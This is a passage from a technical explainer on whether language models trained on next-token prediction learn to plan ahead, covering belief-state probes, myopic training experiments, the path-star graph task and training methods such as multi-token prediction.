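The ideal denoiser's sensitivity to small changes in x also shows how uncertain the ending is. *Statistical validation of calorimeter inpainting with generative diffusion priors* (2026) shows that this sensitivity is proportional to the variance of the clean data given the noisy data. In the two-number example, the slope of the denoiser's single output is (1 − D²)/σ², and 1 − D² is that variance, so the slope shows whether both endings are still plausible.

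At a fixed noise level, the ideal denoiser in this example is a single artificial neuron that multiplies x by 1/σ² and applies tanh. It solves a problem about steering through random kicks without simulating a path or comparing the two endings. Images have far more possible endings, and nobody knows a formula for them, but the example shows that ideal denoising does not in general imply planning.

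### What the hidden states may have to keep

The results so far concern outputs. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked at what a network represents on the way to them. They trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models, which are machines that move at random between a few hidden states and emit a token at each move. An observer who knows how the machine works, but sees only its tokens, can keep track of a belief state, a list of probabilities for the state that the machine is in. After each token x, Bayes' rule updates the belief η to

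η′(j) = Σᵢ η(i) Tₓ(i, j) / P(x)

where Tₓ(i, j) is the probability that the machine emits x and moves to state j if it is in state i, and P(x) is the probability that the observer gave to x.

Shai and colleagues describe a machine that emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats. Suppose an observer joins at an unknown point. If the first two tokens are "01", the random bit comes next, so the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If they are "10", the 0 is equally likely to be the random bit or the start of a new cycle. The next token is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, so the odds are again even. But the token after that is certain to be 0 if the observer first saw "01", and has only a 25% chance of being 0 if they saw "10". A network that discarded this distinction would predict the next token equally well but the following one less accurately.

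This explains why a loss on single tokens can reward information about the distant future. If two pasts lead to different futures, the difference will eventually affect some next-token prediction. A recurrent network carries only its current state forward, and Shai and colleagues cite a proof that this state must hold everything in the past that is relevant to the future if the network is to predict as well as possible. The conclusion is less certain for a transformer, which can use attention to look back at earlier tokens. In the example, it could reread "01" or "10" when the distinction starts to matter.

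The transformers that Shai and colleagues trained kept such distinctions anyway. In their first experiment, the machine had three hidden states, and the possible beliefs about which state it was in formed a fractal inside a triangle. A linear map from the network's final activations, each a vector of 64 numbers, reproduced the fractal. It still did when they fitted the map on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest, but not when they shuffled the beliefs. This was an easy case, because different beliefs also gave different next-token predictions.

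Their second machine emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. It has 36 possible belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next token. Shai and colleagues measured how far apart each pair of belief states was in the network's representation. These distances closely matched those between the true belief states, with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. For distances between next-token predictions, the R² was only 0.31. The network had therefore kept information that its current prediction didn't require. The whole pattern appeared only when they joined the hidden states of all the layers.

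This is good evidence that a network trained only on next tokens contains information about the future, but it isn't evidence of lookahead. The linear map is a probe, and Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network updates its beliefs by anything like Bayes' rule. They also mention a transformer that Rick Goldstein built by hand, which predicts the second machine perfectly without representing its belief states linearly, so a network can make ideal predictions without storing beliefs in this form. Their machines were also small, with at most five hidden states and three kinds of token. For natural language, a full belief state would need far more numbers than a model's hidden state contains, so a real model could keep only a compressed version.

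### The cost of an exact answer

Nobody could compute the sum over continuations directly for ordinary text. With the vocabulary of gpt-oss, there are about 10⁵³ possible ten-token sequences. Blondel and colleagues point out that turning a next-token predictor into rewards takes work proportional to the length of the text, whereas the reverse takes exponential work. Training on examples avoids the calculation because the frequencies of next tokens in the data already reflect how the texts continue. The trained network still has to produce the right probabilities for new contexts in limited time.

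Ideal prediction is probably impossible to compute efficiently for some texts. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) gives the example of a text that begins "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". Its writer can easily produce the text by picking the primes first, multiplying them and putting the product at the start of the sentence. A next-token predictor has to recover the primes from the product, and no known method does this efficiently on an ordinary computer for large enough numbers.

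Lin and colleagues prove a more general result using logic puzzles whose solutions are easy to check but hard to find. For some distributions, a computer can quickly calculate a score for each complete text but cannot feasibly even approximate the correct next-token probabilities. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no amount of training data or computation lets a model approximate them unless its size grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the text.

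A filter like the one in the game example can cause the same problem. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) proves that, if P ≠ NP, there is an efficient language model and an efficient yes-or-no test for which no efficient next-token model can produce exactly the texts that pass. The game's two opening moves are easy to count, but in other cases conditioning on success can be as hard as solving the puzzle that defines success.

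An ideal predictor can give exact next-token probabilities without any practical way to compute many other facts about the future, such as the most likely last word. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) notes that finding the probability that a text of T tokens ends in "love" requires summing over a number of texts that grows exponentially with T. Sampling can estimate this probability, but the estimate is poor if the ending is rare. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) explains that finding the single most probable text can also be hard, even when every next-token probability is quick to compute.

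Cao and Vempala also prove a more encouraging theorem about recurrent networks. It concerns distinguishers, which are programs that classify a stretch of k tokens as coming from the model or from the real data. If the network is large enough and training minimises its next-token loss, no distinguisher of limited size does more than slightly better than chance on average. The proof shows that any successful distinguisher can be used to reduce the model's loss, by lowering the probability of the continuations it flags. A slightly larger network could include this correction, so if a slight increase in size would barely reduce the loss, no such distinguisher can do much better than chance.

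The required size of the network grows only polynomially with k and doesn't depend on the length of the document. But the bound on its running time grows at least exponentially with k, because the improved model in the proof sums over every possible stretch of k tokens. The theorem also assumes that training finds the lowest loss for a network of the given size, which gradient descent may not do. The theorem therefore makes long-range coherence less surprising, but it doesn't show that practical networks achieve this coherence by considering continuations.

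### Reaching the same output without looking ahead

The lay summary of *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* describes a perfect next-token predictor as "acting as if it had planned out its entire response in advance". The main objection to concluding from these results that such a model actually plans is that they constrain only an ideal model's input-output function. The equivalence that Blondel and colleagues prove holds even if that function is a huge table with an entry for every context and token. A model could look up the entry for "an", which already reflects the sum over all continuations, without evaluating any of them.

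In *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention*, Du, Mei and Eisner (2023) apply the point to texts written by people with goals. They argue that a model can predict such a writer by planning ahead when it makes each prediction, or by consulting a table or trained network that stores the results of planning. Planning ahead takes time at every prediction, while storing the results takes memory and training.

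A literal table is only realistic for small problems. For texts of 20 tokens, it would need more than 10¹⁰⁰ entries with the gpt-oss vocabulary. A real network has to compress, which it could do with a short procedure that looks ahead or with a collection of heuristics. Heuristics are a serious alternative because a real model, unlike an ideal one, doesn't need the right answer in every context. Rules that work in the most common situations can achieve most of the possible reduction in loss. The theorems imply little about a model that relies on such rules, since its errors may occur in exactly the contexts where looking ahead would have helped.

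Du and colleagues tested whether explicit lookahead helps by building it into a transformer. Before predicting each token, their model read several continuations sampled from an ordinary language model. One task used sequences of bits that tended to satisfy a logical formula, so the right choice for an early bit depended on what was possible later. Averaged over 50 formulas, the loss was 0.489 for an ordinary three-layer network, 0.476 for the version with lookahead and one extra layer, and 0.476 for an ordinary five-layer network. The five-layer network may have learned to look ahead internally, or it may have learned better shortcuts. On some other tasks, the lookahead model seemed to benefit from the extra computation without using the content of the sampled continuations.

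## Whether training rewards preparing for later tokens

What a real network learns depends on what its training rewards, so the results about ideal predictors don't settle it. Each term of the next-token loss scores a single token, but in a transformer that term depends on computation at many positions. When a model predicts "rabbit" at the end of a couplet, attention can draw on the hidden states at the line break, so changing those states would change the loss. Training computes how a small change in each weight would affect the loss (the gradient), including through those hidden states, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. Training on "rabbit" therefore also adjusts the computation at the line break, where the immediate task is only to predict the first word of the second line.

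### Gradients from later losses

Let ℓⱼ be the loss on the prediction at position j, and let θᵢ be the network's weights as used at position i. The weights are the same everywhere, but giving them separate names shows where each part of the gradient comes from. Because of the causal mask, the gradient of the total loss is

∇L = Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ

In the diagonal terms, where j = i, a position's own loss adjusts the computation there. In the off-diagonal terms, where j > i, a later loss adjusts earlier computation. A text with 64 predictions has 64 diagonal terms and 2,016 off-diagonal ones, but the diagonal terms are much stronger individually. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) found that they were also consistently larger in total during the training of Pythia-410M, an open language model. A loss can still affect computation much earlier in the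 text. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (Monea, Godey and colleagues, 2026) measured gradients from losses up to 512 tokens ahead.

These gradients adjust what the network stores but not which tokens come next, because under teacher forcing the next input is the true token whatever the model predicted. *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, points out that training therefore rewards a model for preparing to predict later text, but not for writing text that is easier to predict.

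### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Wu and colleagues offer two explanations for why hidden states contain information that helps with later tokens. In pre-caching, the network computes something at one position that is useless there but useful later. In the breadcrumbs explanation, the features that best serve the present prediction also help with later ones. A representation of "accountant" that helps a model choose "an" is a breadcrumb because it improves the present prediction, even if it later helps the model predict the noun.

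To distinguish pre-caching from breadcrumbs, Wu and colleagues use myopic training, which removes the off-diagonal gradient terms. Later positions can still read earlier hidden states, but training no longer uses their losses to adjust the computation that produced those states. The resulting model is myopic, meaning that if the past hidden states stay fixed, no change to the weights used for the present predictions would lower the loss on those predictions. The myopia gap is the lowest loss any myopic model can reach minus the lowest loss any model can reach. The gap is large under pre-caching and small under breadcrumbs.

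Wu and colleagues prove that myopic training leads to a myopic model if the loss has a single bowl-shaped minimum and meets some other conditions. Real transformers don't have such a simple loss, so the gaps in their experiments are estimates.

### A task that requires preparation

Their first experiment used a task designed to reward pre-caching. At each position n, a small two-layer transformer received a random number xₙ and a switch that was on with probability p. With the switch off, the right output was xₙ. With the switch on, it was

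sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)

The easy solution is to compute sin(10xₙ) in the first layer at position n, where it is useless, and add up the stored values in the second layer at later positions. Otherwise, the second layer has to compute a complicated function of ten numbers at once.

| Probability p that the switch is on | Ordinary training, loss ÷ p | Myopic training, loss ÷ p |
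|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0074 | 1.26 |
| 0.3 | 0.0030 | 1.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 0.01 | 0.096 | 1.10 |

A model that always outputs zero scores 1.26, so the myopic networks learned little or nothing about the sum. Probes found sin(10xₙ) in the ordinary networks' first-layer hidden states, and a linear probe could not have computed it from xₙ alone. At p = 0.01, there is a 90% chance that no later position needs a given sine, yet the network learned to compute it. Both networks had the same architecture, so the difference comes from the training signal.

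### The myopia gap in language models

The gap was much smaller on ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 language model from scratch on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens. Ordinary training reached a cross-entropy of 3.28 and myopic training reached 3.40, so the myopic model gave the true token about 11% less probability on a typical prediction. A third model, which could not read past hidden states, reached 5.33. The myopic model therefore got 94% of the benefit of reading the past without any training to prepare for later tokens, which favours the breadcrumbs explanation.

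Wu and colleagues also tested whether preparing for later tokens made the ordinary model less accurate on the current one. They trained another network that read its past hidden states from a frozen copy of the ordinary model, so that it could be optimized only for predicting the current token. Its loss was 3.26, which is 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's. They call this difference the local myopia bonus, and its small size suggests that preparation reduced the ordinary model's accuracy very little.

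Wu and colleagues got a different result when they trained the same architecture to multiply numbers of up to five digits, padded with zeros to a fixed length. The padding is trivial to predict, so the model is rewarded for doing arithmetic there only through the loss on later tokens. Padding to ten digits instead of five improved the ordinary model, which then solved 99% of problems with two five-digit numbers. The myopic model's accuracy on those problems fell from 39% to 5%. They suggest that the myopic model did no useful computation on the zeros, and that the longer input made it harder for attention to find the relevant digits.

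Preparation also seems to matter more in larger models. In Pythia models from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap grew with size from the 70-million model upwards. Wu and colleagues describe the larger models as "planning for the future" in a way that small ones cannot, which is a stronger claim than the measurement supports. They also started these runs from checkpoints that had already received ordinary training. Some of the gap may therefore reflect how hard it is to unlearn pre-caching in one short run, and some pre-caching may have survived in the myopic models. The forum post reports informal experiments that avoid this problem by training from scratch. Myopia reduced performance only minimally at 117 million parameters and by more as models grew to 1.5 billion, but the post gives no figures.

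### Later tests

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026), the closest follow-up, found a larger gap. Its small four-layer models reached a loss of 2.53 on children's stories with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. This gap of 0.76 is about six times the one for GPT-2, but the two experiments differed in how much training from later losses they removed. Attention reads an earlier hidden state through two vectors computed from it, a key and a value. Wu and colleagues let later losses train the weights that compute these vectors, but Rofin and colleagues blocked that as well, so their myopic models also lost training in how to make stored information readable.

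Rofin and colleagues add a third explanation, circuit sharing. Because a transformer uses the same weights at every position, a feature that helps with the immediate prediction at one position can also appear at positions where it doesn't help. Othello-GPT, the network trained on random legal moves, represents even squares that don't affect which moves are legal next. When Rofin and colleagues retrained such a network and traced the gradients, they found that pre-caching and circuit sharing both contributed to its representation of those squares, while the immediate loss had no detectable effect. Probes could still read those squares, though less accurately than the squares that mattered for the next move.

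Rofin and colleagues also studied Gemma 2 2B, a language model from Google. For each of 14,565 features, they compared how much deleting it affected the next prediction with how much it affected later ones in total. They then trained linear maps on the model's hidden states to predict tokens up to five places beyond the next one. The maps relied less on features with mainly delayed effects than on those with immediate effects. Rofin and colleagues consider this strong evidence that lookahead comes from breadcrumbs and not from implicit planning. It is good evidence for short distances on typical text. But many of the features with the most delayed effects concerned the structure of computer code, and such a feature could matter much later without identifying any of the next few tokens.

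Monea and colleagues tested whether predicting the next token and preparing for later ones compete for the same hidden states. They inserted an extra position after every token, so that one position stored information for later and the other made the prediction. Compared with a standard transformer, this lowered the loss by 0.042 in a model with 53 million parameters and by 0.068 in one with 1.68 billion. A control model had the same extra computation but did both jobs in the extra position. Its loss was about 0.02 higher at every size than that of the model that separated them, so the two jobs do seem to compete. The larger improvement in bigger models doesn't show that the competition gets worse with size, because the control's improvement over a standard transformer grew too.

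### What the gap does and does not measure

A large myopia gap shows that preparation helps, but preparation need not involve a plan. It can consist of recording something about the past that is useful later. Suppose "Harry Potter" appears in a text and "Harry" appears again later. A transformer can predict "Potter" if the position of the first "Potter" has recorded that the token before it was "Harry". The later "Harry" position attends to the position whose record matches its own token and copies "Potter" from there. Kim (2026), in *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, gave storage and prediction separate networks and found this division of labour. Disabling the three attention heads that did most of the recording raised the loss on tokens that could be copied in this way by 0.095 to 0.202, compared with at most 0.020 for control heads.

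Myopic training can prevent a network from learning to record information that later positions need. Rofin and colleagues trained two-layer networks to output the token that had most often followed "A" in a random sequence. This task requires earlier positions to record whether they came just after an "A". On the first output token, ordinary networks were right at least 99% of the time and myopic ones 76%. There is nothing to plan in a random sequence, so the difference reflects the value of keeping a record.

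A small gap doesn't rule out planning either, because looking ahead can help with the present token. In the forum post's chess example, predicting a strong player's next move may require working out the replies. In a couplet, a representation of "rabbit" could help predict each word that leads up to it. The diagonal terms alone would reward that, and a myopic model could learn it. The model may need more computation if it has to work out the rhyme again at each position, but it is still looking ahead.

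The gap is also an average over all tokens. Suppose one text in a thousand is rhyming verse, one token in ten of that verse is a rhyme word, and myopic training cuts the probability of each rhyme word by a factor of 20. The loss would rise by 3 on those tokens but by only 0.0003 on average, far too little to notice beside a gap of 0.12. The experiments by Wu and colleagues also used texts of only 64 tokens, so they couldn't detect preparation for anything further ahead than that.

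The gap can be small even when a model sacrifices a lot on present tokens to predict later ones better. Wu and colleagues split the gap into the loss that a myopic model saves on present tokens and the loss that it adds on later ones, so saving 0.50 and adding 0.62 would produce the same gap of 0.12 as saving nothing and adding 0.12. Their local myopia bonus of 0.02 makes a large sacrifice unlikely in GPT-2, but they didn't report this bonus for the larger Pythia models.

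### Preparation across denoising steps

Diffusion models also generate their output over many runs of the network, so an early denoising step could in principle prepare for a later one. Standard training doesn't reward this, because it draws only one noise level for each example and runs the network once. The loss at σ = 9 therefore never depends on anything the network computed at σ = 10. A double sum over steps instead of positions would have only diagonal terms, so standard diffusion training is already myopic across steps.

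Within a single denoising step, however, training does reward computation at one position that helps predict tokens at others. *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes how a masked diffusion model predicts every hidden token from the same partly masked text. The model has no causal mask, so the loss at any hidden position can adjust the computation at every other position, before or after it. Visible tokens have no loss of their own, so training rewards the computation at their positions only for helping to predict the hidden ones. The network can work on a rhyme and the words leading up to it in the same pass.

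An ideal denoiser would lose nothing from the missing gradients, because accurate scores at every noise level are enough to sample correctly. A limited network might benefit from keeping its intermediate work. Suppose a masked diffusion model works out that a line should end in "rabbit", but the sampler reveals a different word first. At the next step, the model receives only the revealed words and has to work out the ending again. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that most samplers pass on only tokens and discard the hidden states, a problem that *MetaState* (2026) calls the "Information Island". The first paper also finds that the final hidden states are very similar from one step to the next, so the loss may often be modest.

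Both papers propose carrying information across steps. *MetaState* adds a persistent memory around a frozen model, and the other method passes the previous step's hidden states to the next. *Learned Relay Representations for Forward-Thinking Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) also sends gradients back through successive denoising steps. It argues that this training teaches a model to produce a state that will be useful later, whereas earlier methods, including *MetaState*, only let it learn to use a stored state. Sending gradients back restores the off-diagonal terms across steps, which directly reward pre-caching.

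Some video models have a similar problem between frames. They generate a video in blocks, denoise each block over several steps, and store keys and values that later blocks use. In a common method called Self Forcing, the model trains on its own generated history, but later losses cannot adjust how it stored that history. *Self Gradient Forcing* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes this possible with two passes. The first generates the video without gradients, and the second recomputes the stored keys and values so that losses on later blocks can train the weights that produce them. After training on five-second windows, the model roughly matched Self Forcing on five-second videos and kept people and backgrounds more consistent over 60 and 240 seconds. The generated frames stay fixed in the second pass, so a later loss can change how the model stores an earlier frame, but no gradient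 flows back through the choice of that frame.

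## Where next-token training fails to teach lookahead

Even where training rewards preparation, gradient descent may not find the computation needed to prepare. This problem is different from the compounding of small errors during sampling. In a stronger version of the compounding-error objection, a mistake puts the model in a situation it never met in training, where further mistakes are more likely. Both versions assume that training has produced an accurate next-token predictor, but Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a task on which training fails to produce one.

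### A graph with one difficult choice

In the path-star task, several arms lead away from a start node, and the model has to write out the arm that ends at a given goal. Here is a small graph with two arms of five nodes each, counting the start node, 12, which they share:

- 12 → 7 → 31 → 5 → 20
- 12 → 44 → 9 → 16 → 38

The model receives the eight edges in random order (9→16, 12→7, 5→20, 44→9, 16→38, 7→31, 12→44, 31→5), followed by the start node, 12, and the goal, say 38. The correct answer is 12, 44, 9, 16, 38.

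Under teacher forcing, most of this answer is easy. When the model has to predict 9, its input already contains the true previous node, 44, so it only needs to find the edge that starts with 44. The same lookup leads from 9 to 16 and from 16 to 38, and it never uses the goal. The lookup fails on the first choice, because two edges start with 12. To choose between 7 and 44, the model must determine which arm ends at 38. It could follow both arms to the end, but working backwards is simpler. The edge ending in 38 starts with 16, the edge ending in 16 starts with 9, and the edge ending in 9 starts with 44. This is a simple form of lookahead, because the first step depends on the goal.

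### How the shortcut absorbs the training signal

Bachmann and Nagarajan call the forward lookup the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its trainer. They argue that networks learn it quickly because it is simple. Once a network has learned it, the losses on 9, 16 and 38 are close to zero, and so are their gradients. Predicting those three nodes could have trained the network to trace the arm back from the goal, but it now contributes almost nothing to training. The lost signal includes the off-diagonal gradient terms, through which later losses would otherwise train earlier computation.

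That leaves the loss on a single token, 44. A model that uses the cheat and guesses evenly between the two arms has a loss of log 2, or 0.69, on the first choice in a new graph and zero on the rest. Lowering that 0.69 is hard because the three backward lookups help only if all of them are right. Suppose a network could learn any of ten operations for each step, such as finding a node in the edge list and reading the token one, two or three places before it. There are 1,000 ways to combine three steps, and a combination with only two correct steps usually ends at the wrong node, so it doesn't reduce the loss. For arms of 20 nodes, which take 18 backward lookups, there are 10¹⁸ combinations.

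The count holds only if the network must learn each step separately. Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge that the steps are identical, so a network with a strong tendency to repeat one operation would have only ten possibilities to try. Experiments are needed to determine whether real networks have this tendency.

### Accuracy at chance

A small transformer and Mamba, a recurrent network, were trained from scratch, while GPT-2 Large had already learned from ordinary text. Each was trained on 200,000 graphs with random node labels. On graphs with up to ten arms, the networks fitted the training data perfectly, so they must have memorised the correct first node for each graph. On new graphs of the same shape, they did about as well as picking an arm at random, which is right with probability 1/D for D arms. With two arms of five nodes, the small transformer wrote the correct arm 49.8% of the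 time and Mamba 48.5%. With five arms, the figures were 19.1% and 20.2%. Mamba doesn't use attention, so the failure isn't limited to transformers.

GPT-2 Large did no better, but two changes to its training made a large difference:

| Graph | Chance | Ordinary training | Teacherless training | Reversed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms of 5 nodes | 50% | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 5 arms of 5 nodes | 20% | 19.4% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
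| 10 arms of 5 nodes | 10% | 10.3% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| 20 arms of 5 nodes | 5% | 3.5% | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| 2 arms of 20 nodes | 50% | 49.2% | 0.0% | 99.9% |

In the reversed version, the model writes the arm from the goal back to the start, so each node takes a single lookup. The model learns this version, which shows that next-token training can teach the backward lookup when each step has its own target. Teacherless training keeps the original order but replaces the true earlier nodes in the input with a dummy token. The model then has to predict the whole arm from the graph alone, so the cheat no longer works. GPT-2 Large learned the later nodes first, as expected if it was working back from the goal. But this objective is hard to optimise. The small transformer succeeded only on the smallest graph, and Mamba failed on all of them.

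Other tests support the proposed mechanism. When Bachmann and Nagarajan gave the networks a random first node, the networks followed its arm to the end at least 95.9% of the time on graphs with up to ten arms, whether or not that arm led to the goal. When they gave the small transformer the correct first node, its accuracy hardly fell even on arms of length 40, so compounding errors can't explain the failure.

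GPT-2 Large still scored 50.2% with two arms, about chance, when it was trained to predict only the first node. The first node is therefore hard to learn alone, even without the cheat. The cheat removes the training signal from the other nodes that could have helped, rather than pushing the network away from a solution it would otherwise find.

### Changing the data and keeping the loss

Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, reproduced the failure and then changed how the graph appears in the input. When the question came before the graph and each arm's edges were kept together in order, all 11 training runs succeeded for every number of arms from two to five. This is weak evidence that the models learned lookahead because, as Frydenlund later pointed out, a model can solve this version by finding the goal in the edge list and looking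 back a fixed number of places.

A follow-up, *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025), avoids that problem by training small eight-layer transformers on a continuous supply of new graphs, so that memorising graphs doesn't help. A run counted as a success if the model wrote more than 95% of arms correctly. The table gives the number of successes in five runs that differed only in their random seed.

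| Training | 2 arms, 5 nodes | 5 arms, 5 nodes | 2 arms, 7 nodes | 5 arms, 7 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each arm's edges in order, with the arms interleaved | 5 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Some true earlier nodes hidden | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Any node on the arm as the target | 5 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Branching trees in place of most star graphs | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Arms of mixed lengths, up to the length shown | 5 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
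| Ranking all the remaining nodes | 5 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

The second row shows that part of the difficulty comes from the causal mask. Because information can only move forwards through the input, a network needs different rules for joining two edges depending on which comes first. Listing the edges in order removes the need for one of these rules.

Frydenlund explains the other successes by "subtask decomposition", meaning that training rewards parts of the backward trace separately. In the example above, suppose 44 and 9 are hidden when the model has to predict 16. The forward lookup is unavailable, but 16 is only one step back from the goal. With 44 hidden, predicting 9 takes two steps back, and predicting 44 takes three. The model can lower its loss by learning the first step, then build the second on it. Arms of mixed lengths have the same effect, since an arm of three nodes takes only one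 backward lookup.

The mixed-length result is the strongest evidence against the original diagnosis. The experiment used the ordinary next-token loss with teacher forcing, and the cheat still worked for every node after the first, yet all the runs with short arms succeeded. Removing the cheat is therefore unnecessary if the data reward partial solutions. The ranking method is weaker evidence because it adds a loss that orders all the upcoming nodes, which Frydenlund acknowledges isn't strictly next-token prediction.

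These successes also depend on the size of the graph and the experimental setup. Every method did worse as the arms became longer or more numerous, and even ranking, the best of them, never reached the 95% threshold with three arms of 15 nodes. Training with any node as the target worked in 16 of 20 runs on five-node arms, but in only 3 of 20 when Frydenlund returned to a fixed dataset, a larger set of node labels and a question placed after the graph. A researcher who ran it only once in that setting would probably have concluded that it didn't work.

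Frydenlund also argues that the difficulty has little to do with planning. In one experiment, the models first had to list the two ends of every arm in sorted order, which involves no choice between arms. Only 4 of 80 runs learned the task. The models found the nodes next to the start, for instance, but couldn't match them with the nodes at the far ends. So the hard part is tracing an arm, and the failure is weak evidence about whether networks can weigh alternatives. It is still a failure of lookahead, because tracing the arm is how a model uses the goal to choose the first node.

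### Search on larger graphs

Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, used graphs with a less simple structure than star graphs, whose routes could branch and merge. They trained small transformers to output the next node on a path to the goal. This resembles the version of the path-star task in which GPT-2 Large had to predict only the first node. The small transformers did much better than GPT-2 Large, probably because their training graphs varied in how far ahead the model had to look. The small transformers also had no causal mask.

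The choice of training graphs made a large difference. Randomly generated graphs seldom required looking more than one or two steps ahead, and a network trained on them did poorly when it had to look further. Saparov and colleagues then built a balanced set in which every lookahead distance was equally common and simple heuristics didn't help. After 883 million training examples, a six-layer network was almost perfect on graphs of up to 41 nodes. When they limited training to a lookahead of 12 steps, the network could also manage 13 and 14, but no more.

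Altering attention weights and inputs revealed a likely algorithm. The hidden state for each node stores the set of nodes reachable from it, and each layer merges these sets. If one layer records that 3 is reachable from 1 and 5 from 3, the next layer can record that 5 is reachable from 1. The number of nodes the network can search therefore grows exponentially with the number of layers. This is much more efficient than following one edge per layer, and it covers all the branches at once.

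Yet larger graphs were harder to learn, and larger networks didn't solve the problem. Letting the model write out its search step by step made the task easier, but it still struggled as the graphs grew. Saparov and colleagues infer that standard training won't give future transformers robust search, which extrapolates a long way from small networks trained on a single task. Current language models also learn from rewards in post-training and can write thousands of tokens of reasoning, so these results don't set a limit on their abilities. The results do suggest that a network able to represent a search algorithm won't necessarily learn it from next-token prediction.

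### Training on more than the next token

If the trouble is that a single token has to teach the whole backward trace, one remedy is to have each position predict several tokens. In multi-token prediction, which Fabian Gloeckle and colleagues proposed in this form in 2024, the network has k output layers, and the m-th one predicts the token m places ahead:

loss = − Σᵢ (1/k) Σₘ log qₘ(xᵢ₊ₘ | all tokens up to xᵢ), for m from 1 to k

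With k = 1, this is ordinary next-token prediction. With k = 2, a model given 12 must predict both 44 and 9, and a model given 12 and 44 must predict 16 without seeing 9. These extra targets reward the model for computing parts of the backward trace, much as hiding earlier nodes does. When the model generates text, it uses only the first output layer and still produces one token at a time.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, found that on star graphs with two arms of five nodes, next-token training stayed at 50% accuracy however much data they used. Training the model to predict one extra token reached 100% with 500,000 examples. They then replaced the star with a binary tree that branches at every intermediate node, so the previous node never determines the next one. Next-token training began to work, and improved with more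 data and larger models. Multi-token prediction was still better in most settings, so its advantage doesn't come only from blocking the cheat of inferring each node from the one before it.

Multi-token prediction also helped on other problems, though unevenly. On Countdown, where the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose from 60.3% with next-token training to 64.9% when the model predicted seven tokens. On 3-SAT, a logic puzzle where the model has to find true-or-false values that satisfy every clause, accuracy rose from 10.4% to 87.5%.

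Huang and colleagues explain the effect mathematically for a simplified two-layer transformer on arms of three nodes. Here the token two places ahead is the goal, which appears in the prompt. The second output layer reads directly from the transformer's first layer, so its loss trains that layer to retrieve the goal. The transformer's second layer can then learn to find the edge that ends at the goal. Under next-token training, the two layers must learn their parts together, because neither reduces the loss much without the other. The proof covers only this small case, but an ordinary eight-layer transformer trained on five arms of five nodes showed the same attention pattern.

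The belief state transformer (Hu et al., 2025) uses one network to read the beginning of a text forwards and another to read its end backwards. It learns to predict both the token after the beginning and the token before the end. On a path-star graph, the second prediction is the backward lookup. For example, if the answer ends in 16, 38, the model has to predict the 9 that comes before them. However, *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that the extra token predictions in the belief state transformer and in multi-token prediction consistently made models worse at predicting the next token. The paper's own method, which trains the model to predict its next hidden state, solved close to 100% of path-star problems at every graph size tested.

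Changing the training data can give a model similar help without a new objective. In *Looking beyond the next token*, Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025) copied a later part of the answer and inserted it before the first choice, between two special markers. In the example, the training text might contain 16 between markers before it continues with 44, 9, 16, 38. Predicting that early 16 requires working back one step from the goal, so the ordinary next-token loss now rewards doing so. Pretrained models went from 5% to 100% on graphs with 20 arms of five nodes, even when they wrote the answer without first stating a later node. On graphs with two arms of ten nodes, they stayed near 50% when answering this way, but one version of the method reached 91% when the model first wrote its own intermediate goal, which put part of the plan in the text.

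*Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to predict several future tokens in its hidden states before it writes the next one. The model feeds its last hidden state back in as an extra input and repeats this for a fixed number of steps. Each of these extra states is trained to predict one of the true tokens that follow. The states can all attend to one another, so a guess about a later token can change the guess about the next one. The model then writes only that next token.

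| Task | Next-token training | Extra computation only | Latent lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 Sudoku | 78.0% | 86.0% | 93.5% |
| 9 × 9 Sudoku | 12.5% | 12.5% | 35.5% |
| Finding which of two nodes connects to a root | 80.5% | 82.5% | 91.8% |
| 7 × 7 mazes | 18.5% | 19.5% | 21.5% |

The middle column is a control with the same number of extra positions but no targets for most of them. Depth doesn't explain the gains either, since the lookahead model had only two layers and an ordinary 32-layer transformer reached only 80.0% on the small Sudokus. The maze result is much less convincing, because the improvement over next-token training amounts to six of the 200 test mazes. When Noci and colleagues added the method to two pretrained language models, it roughly matched ordinary training on mathematics and logic, and the models seemed to struggle to learn the lookahead.

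*Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) tests masked diffusion models on the same star graphs. These models can avoid the problem in another way, by filling in the arm backwards from the goal.

### From graphs to ordinary text

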